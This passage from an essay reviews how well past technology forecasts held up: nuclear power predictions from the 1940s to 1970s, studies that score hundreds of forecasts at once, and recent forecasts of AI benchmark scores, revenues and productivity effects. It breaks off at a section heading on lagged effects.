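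Lee DuBridge, an independent physicist and president of the California Institute of Technology, had made more accurate forecasts in a 1947 talk to an association of gas companies. In *The Future of Atomic Energy*, DuBridge (1947) expected that uranium would take 30 to 50 years to become a source of power comparable to the country's electricity production at the time. It took 37 years, as American reactors first generated more than the 1947 total in 1984. He also thought three or four ships might run on nuclear power within ten years. The US Navy had two nuclear submarines in service by then and a third three months later.

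DuBridge also found it "hard to see how uranium power can ever be very cheap". He was right, mainly because of the high cost of the plant, which was one of his two reasons. His other reason was mistaken. He thought uranium was so scarce that reactors would have to run largely on plutonium made from uranium-238, which would take decades to arrange, but prospectors then found far more uranium.

### Why the later forecasts were worse

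American utilities bought few large reactors until General Electric offered to build them at a fixed price. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a New Jersey utility ordered a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in December 1963 for $66 million, or about $100 per kilowatt. General Electric was prepared to lose money on such contracts to lead the market later. In 1966 and 1967, utilities ordered about 50 reactors, which made up nearly half of the new capacity they bought.

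The orders showed only that the asking price was low, although they looked like evidence that nuclear power was cheap. General Electric stopped selling complete plants at fixed prices in 1966 and expected losses on those it still had to build. That year the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, chose reactors for its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama because it expected them to produce electricity at 2.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2.9 for coal. In June 1967 it reported that the cost of nuclear power had risen 15 percent in a year and that the choice between nuclear and coal was now "about a standoff". Weeks earlier, the AEC had raised its forecast for 1980 by more than half.

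Counting the plants that were running, under construction or planned at the end of October 1967 would have given a much more accurate forecast. They added up to 58 gigawatts, about 13 percent more than the country had in 1980. The match is partly luck, because some of those plants were never built and later orders replaced them. But a large reactor took years to build, so utilities had little time to order and finish the other 90 gigawatts that the AEC expected.

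The forecasts for 2000 also relied on demand continuing to grow rapidly. Total American generating capacity grew from 102 gigawatts in 1955 to 480 in 1975, or about 8 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about 3,300 gigawatts in 2000, and the AEC's forecast of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts would have been a quarter to nearly a half of the total. But growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. The same share of the capacity that the country actually had in 2000 would have been roughly 200 to 370 gigawatts. If the AEC was extrapolating in this way, slower growth in demand made its forecast too high by a factor of four, and nuclear power's smaller share of capacity made it too high by a further factor of two to four.

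Nuclear power's share was smaller than forecast mainly because plants became so expensive to build. Utilities had moved quickly to reactors of 800 megawatts and more, when the largest in service produced about 200. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a large core can melt unless emergency pumps cool it. Manufacturers sold the big reactors before anyone had fully tested those cooling systems, and regulators then demanded changes to plants already under construction. Between 1967 and 1974, the time needed to build a nuclear plant rose from 5.5 years to 8.5, while a coal plant still took about 5. Interest and inflation made up nearly half of the average cost of a nuclear plant ordered in 1974.

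Mayer's method shows how strongly construction costs affected the price of electricity. He assumed that a plant's owner had to earn 13.5 percent of its cost each year and that the plant would run at half capacity on average, producing 4,380 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. A plant costing $200 per kilowatt then adds 200 × 0.135 ÷ 4,380, or about 6 mills, to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Utilities expected the reactors they ordered in 1968 to cost about $155 per kilowatt, but the reactors ended up costing about $460. By the same formula, the amount added to each kilowatt-hour rose from about 5 mills to 14, although part of that increase was general inflation.

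Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. The accident, which many people blame for the collapse, did make unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete. No American reactor ordered after 1973 began operating until 2023.

The AEC also had a reason to believe optimistic figures, because until 1975 its job included both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Pessimistic forecasts could also be wrong. In 1967 a Soviet deputy prime minister reportedly said that his country would build no more nuclear power stations because they could not compete, but a large reactor near Leningrad began supplying electricity in 1973.

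### How much cheap energy can change

Some forecasters expected atomic power to transform the whole economy, as a general-purpose technology would. *Into the Atom Age* (September 1954), by the *Economist* columnist Lynceus, called its development one of the great turning points in economic history. Lynceus wrote that uranium could replace 2.6 million times its weight in coal. He expected that power stations and factories would no longer need to be near coalfields, so industry would spread out and old centres such as Pittsburgh and the Rhine would lose their advantage.

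The reformers of the 1920s had said much the same about transmission lines. By 1954 those lines let factories run far from coalfields, so a lighter fuel gave their owners little more freedom in choosing where to build. Lynceus was right that heavy radiation shielding would probably keep reactors out of cars and locomotives, but this also meant atomic power could not replace oil in most transport.

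Economists had found a better way to estimate the effects of atomic power before Strauss made his forecast in 1954. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947) compared the costs of atomic and ordinary power before considering the effects of using atomic power. The Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago, applied the same approach on a larger scale. In *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power*, Marschak and Schurr (1950) compared costs, then examined industries one by one, including aluminium, steel, cement, glass and railways, and finally considered whole economies. A summary of the work, *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), pointed out that capital charges, not raw uranium, mattered to the cost of atomic electricity.

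The direct savings from cheaper energy are limited by energy's share of total costs. If that share is 5 percent, even free energy would cut total costs by only 5 percent, before counting any new uses. Halving the price would cut them by 2.5 percent, which, spread over 20 years, would add little more than 0.1 percent a year to economic growth.

People would use more energy if it became cheaper, but allowing for this changes the result only slightly. If they bought so much more that energy still made up 5 percent of costs, the cost of producing a given output would fall by 3.4 percent, to 0.5^0.05, or 0.966, of its previous level. Atomic power would probably have had a smaller effect, because reactors could replace only the energy that people used as electricity. If electricity made up 2 of the 5 percentage points, halving its price would save 1 percent. A smelter that spent 20 percent of its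 budget on electricity would save 10 percent, so it made sense to study such industries separately, but they are a small part of the economy.

The calculation fails when a new source of energy lets people do something they could not do before, as when electric motors let factory owners rearrange their machines. Schurr recognized this problem in a book that Resources' *The Hazardous Crystal Ball* previewed in 1960. He wrote that coal had made cheap iron and therefore railways possible, and that oil had made cars possible. Replacing one fuel with another had repeatedly set off much larger changes, which was one reason he and his colleagues made no projections beyond 1975.

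They expected atomic power to remain a substitute fuel for making electricity, and thought it unlikely to be economic on a large scale in the United States by 1975. That year reactors supplied 9 percent of American electricity, probably more than they had in mind, but rising costs make it hard to say whether those plants were economic. They were right that atomic power would be used mainly to make electricity. A reactor sends the same current through the same wires as a coal plant, so a factory owner who switches to nuclear electricity has no reason to rearrange the factory.

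Submarines were different because a reactor needs no air and very little fuel. A nuclear submarine can stay underwater for months, which no diesel submarine could do at any price. DuBridge saw in 1947 that submarines were among the most promising uses of atomic power, although a calculation based on the navy's fuel bill would not have included this advantage.

Atomic power never became very cheap, so the effects of very cheap atomic power are arguably untested. DuBridge mentioned a colleague's idea of using reactors to turn seawater into fresh water for southern California, and a low enough price might have made that and other new uses common. France is the nearest thing to a test of wide adoption. It gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, but its economy has not grown noticeably faster than its neighbours', and French households still pay according to how much electricity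 they use.

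## Studies that score hundreds of forecasts at once

Famous forecasts, such as Rutherford's "moonshine", Strauss's electricity "too cheap to meter" and those about Edison's lamp, cannot show how often forecasts succeed, because people remember them for being strikingly right or wrong. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed badly. A few researchers have instead collected large sets of old forecasts and scored them all.

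Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, gives the number of predictions as 1,556. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. But predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

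"Significantly" here is a statistical term. If half of the 1,556 predictions were about effects, a gap of about five percentage points would have been enough to be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is large.

A later study found a similar gap. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) graded nonfiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51 percent) about what technology would be able to do, and in 61 of 173 (35 percent) about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Each writer did worse on the economy and culture than on technology.

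Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, describes the study slightly differently, saying that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better. Armstrong also looked at similar studies of finance, psychology and medicine, concluded that expertise beyond a minimum that people can acquire quickly adds almost nothing to forecasts of change, and advised readers to "hire the cheapest expert".

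That advice goes too far. Much of Armstrong's evidence is about share prices, which already reflect most of what experts know. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year study knew how to recognize a weapons programme, and they clearly beat the generalists.

### A hundred forecasts from 1967

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling prediction). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

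About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2017). The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* divides the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than 50 percent.

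Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected many more of their innovations to come true. They wrote that one could find a "responsible opinion" that called each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. That wording is ambiguous, but the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 more than 83 percent. If they gave each one 90 percent and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time.

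### What counts as success

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored 32 forecasts from the same book and judged 12 of them successful, or 38 percent. These forecasts were part of a larger study that Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned. The study collected 761 usable forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by organizations such as NASA and the United Nations. The researchers had enough time and evidence to check 435 of them, and 152 succeeded, or 35 percent.

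A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Leo Szilard's guess in October 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in six years would fail this test, because the bomb came less than four months before the earliest date allowed. So the 35 percent score measures timing, and many of the events counted as failures may have happened at another time.

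Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used an easier test. They collected 81 forecasts about the technology of land warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use, whether or not armies had bought it in any number. The study therefore mainly tests forecasts of what would be feasible.

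Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army gave each forecast they felt able to judge a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly true. The average was 0.76. But the same judgements can produce other figures:

- 73 percent of the forecasts scored above 0.5.
- 81 percent scored 0.5 or more.
- 89 percent named a line of research that had advanced and that people were still pursuing.

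The last figure is too generous a measure of accuracy, since people can pursue a line of research for decades without producing the predicted weapon. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-term forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army's research laboratory and Perconti its director, so they had some reason to welcome this result. They acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that arrived but that no one in the sample had predicted. Most such studies share this important gap.

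How ambiguous cases are counted can change the result almost as much as the choice of test. Leech's team judged 171 of the three writers' predictions right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. The success rate is 44 percent without those 69, 37 percent if they count as wrong and 52 percent if they count as right.

Vague wording causes many of these disputes. A 1964 report from the research organization RAND predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. One grader could take this to mean vaccines against various common diseases and mark it correct, because doctors had many of those in 2000. Another could take it to mean a single treatment that protects against infections in general and mark it wrong, because no such treatment exists. Mullins and colleagues suspected that the first reading was mistaken, since such vaccines existed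 decades before the forecast, but they had no way to find out what the forecasters had meant.

A small trial suggests how often graders disagree. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, proposed using AI to score more forecasters in the way Leech's team had, and *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* gives the results. OpenAI's o1 model read a newspaper article by Asimov and found ten of the 14 predictions that the human readers had found. It gave seven of the ten the same score as the human graders, and its scores were generally harsher. These results slightly overstate the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to the human ones.

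### Who chose the forecasts

The lowest scores come from Luu, who graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made too few clear predictions for a meaningful percentage.

Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86 percent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated this figure, writing that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were off by a year or two. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and got 7 percent. Near misses explain little of the difference, because without those 12 predictions Kurzweil's claimed score would still be 78 percent. The two sides must have judged many of the same predictions in opposite ways.

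Two other projects, which Karnofsky summarizes, scored predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false, but among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil therefore seems to have done much worse than he claimed, though perhaps better than the 7 percent that Luu found.

H. G. Wells scored much higher than any of these futurists. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, rated the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). About 80 percent were at least partly right, and 60 percent were "extremely accurate". Wells foresaw that most people would travel in their own road vehicles, but he expected the New York area to reach 40 million people, about twice its actual population when Crabtree wrote.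 He also seems never to have considered that nearly as many women as men might take jobs. Crabtree chose a writer already famous for his foresight, so the 80 percent is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556 by Americans, 1890 to 1940 | Had happened or was on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 by Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
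| Mullins | 435 from official and research reports, 1964 to 2000 | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 about land warfare, 1990s | A working system existed, with partial credit | 76% |
| Leech | 389 by three science-fiction writers | Graders judged it right | 44% |
| Luu | Three well-known futurists | Luu judged it right | 3 to 10% |
| The Wilson Quarterly | Dozens by Wells, 1901 | At least partly right | About 80% |

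The choice of forecasts matters even when the scoring rule stays the same. Mullins's company had used the same 30 percent rule in an earlier study of technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, that study found that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those that looked further ahead. The 2018 study found no such decline. In it, forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead 36 percent, and technology forecasts as a group 37 percent. The two studies used different documents, and that alone may explain why only the earlier one found a steep decline.

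Forecasters can also raise their scores by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan gets 100 percent in Luu's scoring because he makes very conservative predictions and mostly bets against other people's bold ones. Futurists have the opposite incentive, since few people buy a book that predicts small changes.

### Extending a trend

Albright thinks that Kahn and Wiener did well on computers and communication because these technologies had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, as anyone could see in 1967. A forecaster only had to assume that the trend would continue and ask what it would make possible. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technologies scored an average of 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

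A steady trend helps most when the forecast allows plenty of time. Suppose that in 1967 some use of computers would become affordable once computing was a thousand times cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, this would take 20 years, and if it halved every three years, 30 years. Either way it would happen before 2000, so someone who predicted it by then would be right even after confusing the two rates. But in a forecast of the actual cost in 2000, the same mistake would compound over 33 years into an error of a factor of about 45.

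Mullins's results seem to favour trends too. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for computer models and 16 percent for asking experts. But half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report on space, and without it the rate for trend analysis falls to about 37 percent, close to the average for all methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, which was unusually vague. It predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, which could describe the bazooka the US Army had introduced in 1942. The differences in success rates may therefore reflect the quality of the reports more than the methods they used.

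Luu found that most of the futurists with poor scores also relied on trends. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many by 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The worldwide figure was higher mainly because poorer countries were catching up. Life expectancy had been rising at a roughly constant or slowing rate, so extending that trend would have given a much more accurate forecast than Kurzweil's.

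Kurzweil also expected the growth of computing power to keep accelerating. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time widely expected the opposite, because they knew that the trend depended on shrinking transistors, which would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. The AEC's forecasters made the same mistake as Kurzweil when they assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing as it had before 1973.

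Correcting for earlier forecasters' mistakes did not work well either. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop, and in 1981 he predicted many space colonies by about 2010.

The forecasters Luu rates more highly had detailed knowledge of their subject and learned from their errors. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. These cases are weaker evidence than the futurists' scores, because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory. They also conflict with Wise's finding that expertise hardly matters. Perhaps forecasters benefit from knowing why a particular trend exists, which many experts in a field may not know.

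### Whether long-range forecasting can work

Muehlhauser concluded that we can so far learn little from past forecasts about how accurate long-range forecasting is. He objects to the forecasts' vague wording and missing probabilities, and to the studies' lack of a good baseline. A forecaster could get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population would exceed five billion in ten years. To know whether 45 percent is impressive, we would need to know how an ordinary educated person, or a simple extrapolation, would have done on the same questions. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by the study's model of such a guess. He adds that few of the original forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their work.

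Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy while Muehlhauser worked there, is more optimistic. Some people had dismissed his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history, saying that nobody can foresee such things, and he wanted to answer them. He chose the three science-fiction writers because they had thought about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. He found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books.

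To account for easy questions, Leech's team rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Among the difficult predictions with a clear result, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall. This is some evidence of real foresight, but the graders already knew what had happened, and it is hard to judge how surprising a video telephone would have seemed in 1964. Writers whose ideas about the future soon looked silly may also have been less likely to stay famous.

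Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both discuss Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent accuracy rate. Muehlhauser stresses that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks that getting 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right is still useful. Both points are reasonable, since a reader who knew about the overconfidence could halve the stated probabilities and still learn something from the list.

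Karnofsky's evidence is strong enough to show that people can say something useful about technology decades ahead. But it doesn't justify applying a success rate of 40 or 50 percent to a new forecast, because the rates in these studies range from 3 to 100 percent, depending on who made the forecasts, who chose them and how they were scored. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay similarly objected that it makes no sense to ask whether long-range forecasting works in general, since some questions are trivially easy and others are impossible. Mullins's figures give this some support. With the same rule and many of the same documents, 41 percent of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 19 percent of forecasts about the economy.

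## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

AI researchers have made overconfident forecasts about timing since the field began. In 1955 the organizers of its founding workshop at Dartmouth College thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

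In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. (This is a different Armstrong from the one who wrote *The Seer-Sucker Theory*.) More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. Experts' predictions were much like other people's, and newer predictions were much like those that had already failed. That is a good reason to distrust such dates, but the newest predictions can't be scored yet, because a forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 gives a date between 2027 and 2037.

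### Scores on AI tests

Better evidence comes from recent forecasts with clear questions and deadlines. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters entered the tournament whose participants had trouble setting a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of its 172 questions. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Much the same improvement in AI models led to all four misses, so they are closer to one error than to four separate ones.

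The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth as much as the lower of the two median forecasts. Adjusting every technology forecast to expect faster progress would have made these forecasts worse. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend.

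People who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it were better at forecasting its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five tests. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, 13 too low on a test of computer use and 7 too high on a programming test.

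Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The table combines his figures with Epoch AI's. Revenue is annualized, meaning the current rate is scaled up to a full year.

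| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's survey | 40% | 41% |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
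| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's survey | 2% | 0.6% |

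Todd's forecast of 32 percent on FrontierMath was higher than most, and he did not expect 97 percent until 2030. He gives two reasons for his miss. After progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, although on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Extending the trend was harder than this makes it sound, because a forecaster had to decide whether OpenAI's o3 model was part of the trend or a lucky jump. One common method assumes that the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. The best score was 2 percent when Epoch AI's survey began and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, so the odds had grown about 34-fold. At that rate the score would have reached 91 percent by September 2026, very close to the true figure. But o3, which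 appeared within weeks of the survey's launch, is listed at 24 percent. Starting from that score, the same method predicts only 55 percent.

AI's progress in research mathematics surprised people even more than its progress on the tests. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, who gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

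### The loudest predictions

According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. He suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. A delay of up to a year matters little to whether AI is overhyped, but it is a large error in a timing forecast. Mullins counted a six-month forecast as correct only if the event happened within about two months of the predicted date, so most forecasts with delays in this range would fail.

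AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which one came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four failed. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Amodei, Musk and Altman all run AI companies. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks as false a claim that an AI agent called Manus would need only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

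One reason these lists seem to contradict Todd is that the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest public predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Another is that three of its four failures were about how far AI would take over people's work, while most of Todd's examples are test scores. The ledger is too small to show a general pattern, but it illustrates that someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon employers will depend on it.

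A disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters is nearly settled. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI with ten professionals who were forecasting at the same time, and the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best AI systems was too small to distinguish from chance. Although humans still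 took the top four individual places, Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

### Forecasts of productivity

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely, even when economists use almost the same formula. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain in total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those worth automating, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. His figures give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose a higher value for each and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both estimates with three scenarios published in 2026 by Anton Korinek and colleagues, who used a similar formula.

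| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those where firms use it | Productivity gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.7% by 2030 | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 3.1% by 2030 | 0.51 points |
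| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 13.4% by 2030 | 2.10 points |

None of these forecasts has reached its deadline, and official statistics may never be precise enough to confirm the smallest. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The preliminary figure, in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is more than four times the yearly effect Acemoglu forecast. An extra 2 points a year would be easy to see in the statistics, but no increase that large has appeared. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the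 average since 1947.

Acemoglu's assumptions can be checked sooner than his result. His first two figures imply that firms would profitably use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years (0.20 × 0.23). People were already using it for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. A worker may use AI without saving any money, so the two measures aren't the same, but the comparison suggests he expected too little adoption. His estimate of total gains could still be right if the savings are smaller than he assumed.

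Early evidence showed modest time savings from ordinary office use of AI. In *AI saves about 3% of your hours*, Sumi (2026) describes a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. Chatbots saved 2.8 percent of working hours and had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in common use.

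Forecasts of growth and jobs are less extreme than the debate about AI might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-term official and private forecasts, and expected the share of people working or looking for work to fall slightly. The survey ended in February 2026, so it is too early to score these forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

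### More code and less extra software

Software development offers the clearest view of how gains in capability translate into gains in output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that go to users.

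Lines of code rose about 17-fold, which shows how badly a forecaster could go wrong by measuring the wrong stage. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarizes the explanation as human bottlenecks, since people still have to review and approve what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which is low and means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a single stage where code, C, and human effort, H, both start at 1 and matter equally, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

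That limit holds only while people do the reviewing. If AI takes over reviewing too, H also rises, and the gain could be much larger. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck at 718 firms, where, after AI agents arrived, reviews took longer and more code needed revision.

The study also bears on the economists' third assumption, how much AI cuts costs. If developers worked the same hours, 180 percent more commits would cut the cost of each commit by 64 percent, but 30 percent more releases would cut the cost of each release by only 23 percent. Acemoglu assumed a 27 percent saving, and Aghion and Bunel assumed 40 percent. Even 23 percent may overstate the saving, because total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But they could not see software that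 companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

### Whether effects have lagged as they did with electricity

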